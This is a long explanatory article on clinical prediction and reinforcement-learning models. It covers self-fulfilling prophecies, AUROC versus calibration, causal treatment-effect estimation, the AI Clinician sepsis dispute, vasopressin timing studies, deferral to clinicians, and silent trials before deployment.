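Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input one weight. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see that weight and change it. They knew ways to correct the networks for asthma too, but worried that the networks contained similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to rate them as low risk.

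Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a newer type of model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, so people can inspect and edit each part. Its AUROC was 0.86, slightly above the 0.84 of logistic regression on the same data. In this model too, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with those conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed this.

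Caruana and colleagues suggested either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Both edits would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit, but neither would make its risk estimates correct. Without the term, the model would predict the same risk for otherwise similar patients with and without asthma, although the researchers say that asthma patients have a much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. Redrawing the term requires choosing how much asthma raises the risk, and records contain little evidence on this if hospitals rarely sent these patients home.

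### How a harmful model can keep a good AUROC

The pneumonia team noticed the problem before using its models on patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if a hospital started using such a model and then checked its performance.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to cut back because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited. They now die even sooner, and the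 model separates the two groups better than before.

The formal version assumes that each patient either has or lacks some feature X, such as a fast-growing tumour. Before the model, the hospital treats everyone or no one, a policy written π₀. Afterwards, it treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, a policy written π_f. The mix of patients stays the same. The model is self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after the change:

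AUROC(π_f) ≥ AUROC(π₀).

It is harmful if a group of patients does worse under the new policy. If Y = 1 means survival, this condition for the group with X = x is

p_f(Y = 1 | X = x) < p₀(Y = 1 | X = x).

A harmful self-fulfilling prophecy meets both conditions.

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients, half of whom have a marker of severe disease. Of the 100 patients with the marker, 60 die, as do 30 of the 100 without it. A model trained on these records predicts a 60% risk of death for patients with the marker and 30% for those without it. The hospital decides that treating patients with the marker is mostly futile and stops, and 90 of the next 100 die.

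| | Everyone treated | Only patients without the marker treated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 patients with the marker | 60 | 90 |
| Deaths among 100 patients without it | 30 | 30 |
| Total deaths | 90 | 120 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With everyone treated, the 90 patients who died and the 110 who survived form 9,900 pairs. The model ranks 4,200 of these correctly because only the patient who died had the marker. Another 4,500 have tied scores and count as half, so the AUROC is (4,200 + 2,250) / 9,900 = 0.65. After the change, 6,300 of the 9,600 pairs are correct and 3,000 are tied, so the AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81. The new policy has caused 30 extra deaths, but someone who monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

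A model's AUROC can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose treatment makes no difference to patients without the marker, so 30 of them die either way. A second hospital has never treated anyone, and its model has an AUROC of 0.81. The hospital then uses the model to find and treat high-risk patients, which saves 30 lives and lowers the AUROC to 0.65. A monitoring team might then switch off a model that was helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility changes how to interpret results such as the AUROC of 0.63 that Michigan researchers found for Epic's first sepsis model. They give no evidence that the alerts had helped patients there.

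In this simple setting, only one group's treatment changes. The AUROC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together. Someone who knows the old and new policies can therefore tell whether the change did harm.

| Old policy | New policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only low-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |
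| Treat no one | Treat only low-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table does not include the model's accuracy on past patients. A model can therefore pass external validation, a test on patients from another place or period, and still lead to a harmful policy.

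Van Amsterdam and colleagues used simulated data, so their results show that harmful self-fulfilling prophecies are possible but not how common they are. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Real models have many inputs, and past doctors usually treated some patients and not others. The proofs don't cover either situation. The researchers recommend using the table only to check models that hospitals have already used without proper evaluation.

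Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical rule for ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, and this excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival may then worsen. If ECMO later improved enough to help them, the hospital's records wouldn't show it, because none of these patients would have received it.

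Records can mislead even when the prediction changes nobody's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, the record doesn't show whether the patient would have died anyway. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would reduce the problem, but the patients given more weight may be those whose doctors had unrecorded reasons for hope, and their survival could make treatment look more effective for other patients than it is.

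### Why steady calibration means that nothing changed

Unlike the AUROC, a calibration check would reveal the harm in the worked example. The model predicted that 60% of patients with the marker would die, and 90% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, which the AUROC measures.

They also prove a more surprising result. Suppose a model is calibrated on past patients and the hospital then treats some patients but not others on the basis of its predictions. The model stays calibrated only if, for every value of x,

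π₀(x) = π_f(x) or p(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) = p(Y₀ = 1 | X = x).

Here Y₁ is the outcome with treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it. The first condition means that the group's treatment has not changed, and the second that treatment doesn't affect the group's risk. In the example, the 60% prediction could remain correct only if the hospital kept treating patients with the marker or if withholding treatment didn't change their chance of dying. So if the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has changed nobody's risk of the predicted outcome.

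Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That is too strong if the treatment has harms that the label leaves out. If a hospital stopped giving radiotherapy to patients whose survival it doesn't improve, those patients would avoid the side effects and the hospital's survival model would stay calibrated. The theorem also doesn't imply that a poorly calibrated model has helped patients, since observed deaths may differ from predicted ones because treatment helped, because it harmed, or because the patients changed for unrelated reasons.

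### Predicting risk under a named treatment

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that a prediction system in use is an intervention, because it changes decisions and, through them, outcomes. It therefore recommends that designers specify the decision along with the prediction. For example, "predict heart disease" means predicting it in a certain mix of patients whose doctors follow certain protocols for tests and drugs. If the protocols change, the risk changes too.

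Developers can start by stating which treatment a predicted risk assumes. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes four ways to do this for patients who are untreated at the time of prediction but may start treatment later.

| Option | What the model predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Risk of the outcome, whether or not treatment starts | Heart attack or stroke in people who may start statins |
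| Composite | Risk of either the outcome or treatment | Cardiovascular death, heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart |
| While untreated | Risk of the outcome before treatment starts | Death on the waiting list for a liver transplant |
| Hypothetical | Risk of the outcome if treatment never starts | Natural pregnancy without IVF |

Only the hypothetical option can help doctors decide whether to start the treatment. The other three depend on how often and how soon doctors treated similar patients in the past, so their predictions can become wrong when doctors act on them.

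QRISK3, the ten-year risk score for heart disease and stroke, was developed using records of people who were not taking statins at the start, but it ignored whether they began taking them later. Suppose that people with certain characteristics have an 11% risk without statins. Half of them start statins immediately, which cuts their risk by a quarter, to 8.25%. The average risk in the records is then about 9.6%. The next patient with these characteristics will get that score, which is low partly because doctors gave statins to people like her. A clinic that offers statins to patients with a score above 10% will not offer them to her, although her untreated risk is above the threshold.

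One way to handle treatment is to follow patients only until they start it and then drop them from the analysis, as if they had moved away. For patients waiting for a liver transplant, this overestimates how many die on the list, because the analysis treats those who received a liver as though they were still waiting. The method correctly estimates patients' risk without treatment only if those who start treatment have the same outlook as similar patients who don't.

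### Adjusting for treatment that starts later

To estimate the untreated risk, developers can give extra weight to patients who stayed untreated. If 80 of 100 similar people started statins, the other 20 would each count five times to represent all 100. Van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions that all such estimates need.

*Exchangeability* means that developers have measured and adjusted for everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. If doctors gave statins to people who looked unwell and nobody recorded that impression, the 20 untreated people would be healthier than the 80 they represent. Developers usually also need later measurements, since a high cholesterol reading in year three may prompt a prescription. *Positivity* means that some patients of every kind went untreated. The pneumonia records would fail this test if every patient with asthma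 had gone to intensive care. *Consistency* means that untreated patients in the records have the same risk as they would if the treatment did not exist. It could fail if people took better care of themselves when they knew no drug was available.

*Invited Commentary* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses a simpler method that Xu and colleagues used for statins. They fixed the drug's relative effect in the model at the value from randomised trials and estimated the other parameters. The drug's effect therefore comes from patients assigned statins at random, rather than from records in which doctors chose whom to treat. However, the method assumes that statins work as well for the model's patients as for the trial participants, and it ignores the uncertainty in the trial results. Sperrin and colleagues recommend using it alongside methods that estimate the effect from the records,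 since the two approaches depend on different assumptions.

Testing the adjusted model is harder than building it, because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Xu and colleagues calculated these missing outcomes using the same statin effect they had built into the model, so an error in that effect would carry over into the test. Sperrin and colleagues suggest testing on older records or records from places where few people receive the treatment, but those patients may differ in other ways. They point out that a doctor who prescribes a statin may also recommend exercise or quitting smoking, so researchers need to define "untreated" carefully.

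### Estimating what treatment would change

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know whether the patient will do better with it than without it, and knowing the untreated risk is not always enough to determine that. Liu and colleagues contrast this decision with whether to carry an umbrella, which depends only on whether it will rain, because the umbrella works in any rain and doesn't affect the weather.

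The quantity the doctor needs is the conditional average treatment effect, the average difference that treatment makes for patients with inputs X:

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X].

If treatment makes no difference to patients without the marker, the worked example gives these values.

| | With the marker | Without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death if treated | 60% | 30% |
| Risk of death if untreated | 90% | 30% |
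| Reduction in risk from treatment | 30 percentage points | None |

The last row shows that treatment saves lives only among patients with the marker, but the original model gave only the first row, which made these patients look like poor candidates for treatment.

Randomised trials are the most reliable source for estimates of how much treatment changes a patient's risk, because chance decides who receives treatment. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) explains how developers can model the risk with and without treatment and subtract one from the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that this requires large, good trials with detailed patient data. A trial that clearly shows treatment works on average often can't show whether the effect differs between kinds of patients.

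With ordinary records, the same subtraction can mislead because of confounding, meaning treated and untreated patients differ in ways that affect their outcomes. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) gives the example of a drug that doctors prescribe only for mild cases. Patients who take it will do better than those who don't, even if it has no effect.

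Changing an input by hand doesn't solve the problem either. Sperrin and colleagues have heard of users entering a lower body mass index into QRISK to see how much losing weight would help a patient. But the resulting score describes people who already had that lower index, not the effect of losing weight. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about research on hospital stays after heart surgery. Clinicians wanted to know what they could change to shorten stays, such as operating room staffing, but the best predictors of a long stay may not be the best things to change.

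Doctors can often use a simpler calculation that combines a patient's untreated risk with the average treatment effect from trials. This is a reasonable guide when a drug reduces everyone's risk by about the same proportion, so that the patients at highest untreated risk gain the most. A 25% relative reduction, for example, lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points but a 4% risk by only one. Cholesterol-lowering drugs probably come close to this pattern. The calculation would not be enough for the cancer patients in van Amsterdam and colleagues' example, because radiotherapy worked much better on some tumours than others.

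### When plain risk prediction is enough

Krishnadas and colleagues argued in a 2025 article on psychiatry that prediction models may be futile or even harmful if they ignore causes. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) reply in *Precision psychiatry* that this is an overstatement. They accept that choosing between treatments requires causal methods. But those methods rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test, and many uses of a risk score don't involve such a choice.

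One such use is planning. Removing the effects of treatment would give a manager staffing next week's beds a worse forecast. Patients and families may also want to know what to expect, and Sperrin and colleagues give palliative care as an example. But such a forecast is valid only while usual care stays roughly the same, and it no longer serves only to inform if the family uses it to decide whether to continue treatment. Researchers can also use risk scores to choose trial participants.

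A plain risk score can also guide decisions if the response helps nearly everyone with the predicted condition. Sepsis alerts come close to meeting this requirement if early treatment helps most patients with sepsis, but they must still identify those patients and prompt clinicians to act. According to Liu and colleagues, some alert systems have increased treatment, and a before-and-after comparison of another suggests that it reduced deaths. By contrast, Epic's first sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis in one evaluation while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

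Knowing a patient's risk under usual care also helps clinics decide who needs extra care. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe OxMIV, a tool that Fazel helped to validate, which estimates the chance that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. A high score means that the person's risk is high despite the care such patients usually receive, so a clinic might offer more frequent visits, treatment for drug use or help with housing. A low score doesn't show that the person would be safe with less care than usual. If a clinic used low scores to decide whose visits to cut, it could repeat the mistake that the pneumonia researchers avoided.

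## Learning treatment recommendations from past decisions

Doctors in intensive care make a series of treatment decisions, and each one affects the patient's condition at the next. A litre of fluid given at noon affects the patient's blood pressure at four o'clock, which affects whether they then need another drug. Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI for choosing such sequences of actions. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) cites attempts to use it for HIV, epilepsy and sepsis.

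### How a system learns a treatment policy

A state is a summary of the patient's condition at one moment, an action is a treatment, and a reward is the score for what happens next. A treatment policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

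A program can learn to play a video game by trial and error, but hospitals can't let a program experiment on patients, so developers use retrospective data. For each patient state and action, they count how often patients then moved to each other state.

Suppose survival scores +100 and death −100. In the records, 90% of patients who become stable survive, so that state is worth 90 − 10 = 80. Half of those who get worse survive, so that state is worth 0. Among patients with low blood pressure, 60% become stable after more fluid, and 70% after a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Fluid is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 and the vasopressor 0.7 × 80 = 56, so the policy recommends the vasopressor. In general, the value of action a in state s is

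Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, P is its probability, R is its immediate reward and V is the expected reward from then on. The computer repeats this calculation for all states until no change of action would raise the expected reward.

The calculation treats the difference between 60% and 70% as an effect of the drug, although confounding could also explain it.

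### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from the Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC database (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They chose these two treatments because doctors vary widely in how they use them and nobody knows the best strategy.

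The team took up to 72 hours of each patient's record, divided it into four-hour blocks, and described each block with 48 variables, such as vital signs and blood tests. A clustering algorithm grouped the blocks into 750 states. Combining five dose levels for fluid with five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with no other rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. The team excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times so that the system would not recommend untried treatments.

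The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician and tested the chosen one on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, using death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival wasn't available. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' decisions and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

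With survival scored at +100 and death at −100, the claimed value of 84.5 implies that no more than about 8% of patients would die, about half the 16.4% who died in hospital in the test data. According to the paper, attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Better dosing of existing drugs might still achieve a reduction that large, but the claim needs strong evidence, and nobody had treated a patient according to the new policy.

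### Estimating the results of a policy nobody has tried

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's results from data produced by an old one. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. The weight for patient i is

wᵢ = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

the product, over all of the patient's decisions, of the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. If Gᵢ is the patient's total reward, the weighted version used for the AI Clinician estimates the new policy's value as

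V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose doctors made ten treatment decisions for each of 20,000 patients, and each decision had a 50% chance of matching the new policy. About 20 patients, or 1 in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰), would have been treated according to the policy throughout. The estimate gives each of them a weight of 1,024 and everyone else a weight of zero, so a single death among those 20 changes the estimated mortality by about five percentage points.

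Gottesman and colleagues report that a sepsis policy evaluated on 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. The effective sample size is larger when the new policy stays close to what doctors already do, so they expect the method to be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

For the evaluation, the AI Clinician's developers softened the policy to take the recommended action 99% of the time and the others 1% of the time. This kept a patient's weight from falling to zero when the clinician's action differed from the recommended one. But if the other 24 actions share that 1% equally, each mismatch still makes the weight more than 2,000 times smaller than a match would, other things being equal.

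### The dispute over the evidence

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of giving no fluid and no vasopressors to anyone scored higher than the doctors' decisions in most of the original paper's 500 versions. They argued that the evaluation favoured policies that differed from the doctors' in difficult cases. If a patient died despite good treatment, the death counted against the doctors but hardly affected a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

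In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug policy scored well because the method discards patients who received any drug and so evaluates only the healthiest. They said the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same bias, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that it had not simply learned to leave patients untreated. But the weights are supposed to correct for differences between patients, and the researchers conceded that this correction failed for the no-drug policy. They gave no direct evidence that it worked for the AI Clinician.

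The two groups also disagreed about the states. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and, after a doctor gives a vasopressor, recover within the same four-hour block. The block's summary may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the system could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. The states also leave out trends, so a patient who is getting worse can look the same as one who is recovering. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data. They also simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy, and predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. That is a good check on the model of usual care, but it doesn't test whether the model predicts correctly when treatment changes.

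The developers reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, almost a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Even at 5%, only one patient in 400 would receive the recommended action at two decisions in a row.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure. This is weak evidence about the original because they used different time blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues also argued that a single patient proves little. The objections to the states and the evaluation don't depend on that example.

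Two limitations weaken the finding that mortality was lowest when the doses given matched those recommended. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis averaged each patient's dose differences, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a match. Patients whose doses were far from those recommended may also have been sicker to begin with.

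Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready for clinical use. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) still listed it as not deployed.

### Why more records don't solve two of the problems

More data enlarges a small effective sample. With two million patients instead of 20,000, about 2,000 would have followed the new policy throughout. But more records of the same kind don't remove hidden confounding, which comes from unrecorded differences between patients.

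Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state, but half look ill to their doctors and half look well. The doctors give vasopressors mostly to those who look ill. The drug lowers mortality from 50% to 40% in patients who look ill and makes no difference to those who look well.

| | Deaths with vasopressor | Deaths without vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who look well | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
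| Patients who look ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All patients, as the record shows them | 170 of 500 (34%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The system has only the last row, so it learns to avoid a drug that helps half the patients and harms none. A million records would give the same 34% and 18% and increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. Recording what the doctors noticed, or assigning the drug at random, would fix the problem.

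The other problem is that some kinds of patients almost always received the same treatment. This lack of overlap violates the positivity assumption described earlier. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that if no patient in a state received vasopressors, the system cannot recommend them there. If every hospital follows the same guideline, collecting more records from those hospitals won't show what happens when doctors depart from it. If doctors made a few exceptions, more records will contain more of them, but the doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for treating those patients differently.

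### Starting with one decision

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that avoids much of this difficulty by narrowing the question. Developers should choose a single decision made at a clearly defined time, with few options and no firm guideline, so that similar patients will have received different treatments. Before modelling, they should ask clinicians what influences the decision and check that the records contain that information. If the data can't support the question, they should change the question or stop.

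The team applied this to patients hospitalized with heart failure whose kidneys began to fail. Diuretics remove excess fluid, which helps the heart but can reduce blood flow to the kidneys. The decision was whether to lower the dose, or to maintain or raise it, within 48 hours of a rise in creatinine, a sign of worsening kidney function. The records covered 2,157 hospital stays. The outcome was how far creatinine returned to its admission level within a week, with 100% meaning a complete return.

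To check overlap, the researchers estimated each patient's propensity score, the probability of receiving a given treatment based on the recorded inputs. In the 530 test stays, 461 patients had scores in the range where both options were reasonably common. The table shows the estimated results of several policies, including the two best learned ones.

| Policy | Return of creatinine to baseline | Readmission for heart failure within 30 days |
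|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 22.1% | Reference |
| Maintain or raise every dose | 13.4% | Lower |
| Lower every dose | 37.6% | Higher |
| Learned policy (boosted trees) | 40.9% | Lower |
| Learned policy (ridge regression) | 45.8% | Higher |

The ridge policy beat the doctors' decisions in 9,972 of 10,000 resamplings of the test data. Neither learned policy was clearly better for creatinine than lowering every patient's dose, which needs no model.

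Gutman and colleagues say that weak agreement between models built in different ways is a warning sign, possibly of hidden confounding. Their own models agreed only weakly, and the estimated return to baseline ranged from 20.2% to 45.8% depending on the method. Picking the best model after seeing the test results also makes that model look better than it is likely to be on new patients. They conclude that the ultimate test would be a clinical trial.

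### What a reward leaves out

The kidney study shows why the choice of reward matters. The ridge policy was the best when judged by creatinine alone, but it was estimated to lead to more heart failure readmissions than current care. The boosted-tree policy appeared to improve both outcomes. The readmission figures are uncertain, though, because patients who die within 30 days can't be readmitted, so a policy could look better if more patients died.

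Sepsis researchers face a similar choice between rewarding survival and rewarding short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues objected that the AI Clinician's reward left out these short-term goals, which they thought kept the system from learning what the drugs are for. Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes worsened survival. Gottesman and colleagues warn that rewarding blood pressure alone could lead to harmful doses of vasopressors.

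Survival is the better of the two, but it still misses much of what patients care about. The AI Clinician's reward was +100 both for a patient who went home well and for one who survived 90 days with severe disabilities. It also could not represent a patient's preference to stop treatment rather than spend weeks on life support. The developers excluded patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. This kept misleading examples out of the training data, but it also removed many cases in which the goal of care had changed.

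*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead tries to learn the objective from clinicians' notes. Notes can describe aspects of recovery that a survival label leaves out, but a reward learned from them may reflect clinicians' priorities more than patients'.

### When to start vasopressin

The largest recent study of this kind addresses a narrower question than the AI Clinician did. Patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to find out when to add it, with data from 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals.

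The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%, according to a summary by Lesnick on JournalFeed, a site that reviews medical papers. It also recommended starting the drug earlier than doctors did, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Patients whose care matched the recommendation had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

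*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a summary by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, makes clear that OVISS used only past records. No doctor treated a patient on the model's advice. Papareddy and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a prospective trial. The study's strengths are that the researchers trained the model on patients from five Californian hospitals, tested it on three other datasets, and repeated the analysis under different assumptions.

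Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, examine weaknesses in the vasopressin study. The model's reward was −20 for a death and +1 each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so, ignoring discounting, 20 reductions could cancel out a death. The data also lacked important influences on survival, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics. The study's E-value was 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor that made both vasopressin and the outcome 1.46 times as likely could account for the whole association. Murray and colleagues add that the study compared the model with simple rules that start vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest, which made the rules easier to beat.

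Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a smaller benefit, or none. Their pooled relative risk of death is 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The trials don't refute OVISS, because the benefit may depend on timing and they did not test the model's rule. But when a result from records is much better than trial results, confounding is more likely to explain part of it.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial, VASSPR, that compares starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute with waiting until they reach 0.4. The results could show whether starting earlier saves lives, but not whether the OVISS model chooses the right moment for individual patients, because the trial uses fixed thresholds.

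### What deferring to clinicians can fix

A system can defer to the clinician for some patients instead of recommending a treatment. Gutman and colleagues' framework does this when the propensity score is extreme, or when the plausible range for the treatment's effect includes both benefit and harm. In the kidney study, the stricter version of this rule left the decision to the clinician for 139 test patients in addition to those outside the overlap range.

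Deferral handles lack of overlap well, because the system makes no recommendation where it has no treatments to compare. It also prevents confident advice based on a handful of patients. But if doctors have always given a certain kind of patient the wrong treatment, deferral leaves that treatment in place, and no one can detect the mistake from the records.

Hidden confounding is harder to handle, because developers must assume how strong it is to set when the system defers. The kidney study allowed for unrecorded variables that change the odds of treatment by a factor of about 1.1. In the vasopressor example above, looking ill changed the odds by a factor of four. A system built on the kidney study's assumption could confidently advise against the drug. A doctor who sees that the patient looks ill might overrule it, but only if she knows that the system lacks this information.

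Deferral doesn't correct the reward either. A system trained to improve creatinine can predict with high confidence that a lower diuretic dose will help the kidneys, and so it won't defer, even if the patient's main concern is breathing comfortably at home. The doctor can account for the patient's priority if the recommendation is clearly labeled with the outcome it is meant to improve.

Estimates of a deferring policy's value also depend on assumptions about how doctors will behave. Gutman and colleagues use the actual outcomes of deferred patients and, for everyone else, the outcomes expected if doctors follow the advice. If the 60% of patients who receive advice would recover 50% of their kidney function on average, and the deferred 40% recovered 20%, the policy's estimated value is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. The actual value would differ if doctors rejected good advice, or treated deferred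 patients differently because the system gave no advice.

Researchers have begun to study these reactions using written cases. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how the AI Clinician influenced doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares how often critical care physicians chose the best treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always agreeing with the AI. It also counts choices close to the recommended dose separately from those further away, since advice can affect a doctor who doesn't follow it exactly.

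## Testing the model at the hospital that will use it

Before clinicians act on a model's output, its developers and the hospital can test it in four ways, each closer to real use than the last. The first test uses held-out patients, whom the developers set aside at random before training. The second uses patients from a later period, and the third uses patients from another hospital. The fourth is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patient data but clinicians don't see its output. The first three tests need only stored records, so a bad result in one of them can save the expense of a silent trial.

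| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients | The model has memorised quirks of its training patients | Effects of a new time, place or data source |
| Later period | Patients, treatments or coding have changed | Differences between hospitals |
| Another hospital | The model depends on one hospital's habits or equipment | How it will do at a third hospital |
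| Silent trial | Inputs arrive late or not at all, or alerts are too frequent | How clinicians will respond, and whether patients benefit |

None of the four can show that the label itself is the wrong one.

The third and fourth tests are easy to confuse because both use patients who are new to the model. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that only the silent trial also tests whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or too many alerts would make the model impractical. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends counting how often the model is run on patients of a kind it doesn't support.

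### When live data differ from stored data

Researchers in Toronto trained a model on ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random 20% of the images that they had held out. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AUROC fell to 0.50 when they ran the model on new patients between August and December 2020. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 0%, so the model was flagging every kidney as blocked.

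The main cause of the model's poor performance was the image files. The training images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the original model, its AUROC rose to 0.84. The team had first suspected a change in the patients. The new infants were younger, at an average of 35 weeks compared with 61, and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

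No test on the original images could have revealed this fault, because they had all gone through the same processing. The team didn't rely on the corrected result, since it came from the same patients who had exposed the fault. They retrained the model with those patients included and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidney scans, where the AUROC was 0.92.

Faults in the data feed are usually less obvious, and they can happen at the same time as real changes in patients. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately. Their model estimated each inpatient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They had trained it on 175,934 stays at the University of Michigan between 2013 and 2017, using a research database. Records reach that database between a day and a week after staff enter them, too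 late for a daily prediction. The team therefore built a second feed that delivered current data within eight hours, and ran the model on it silently from July 2020 to June 2021.

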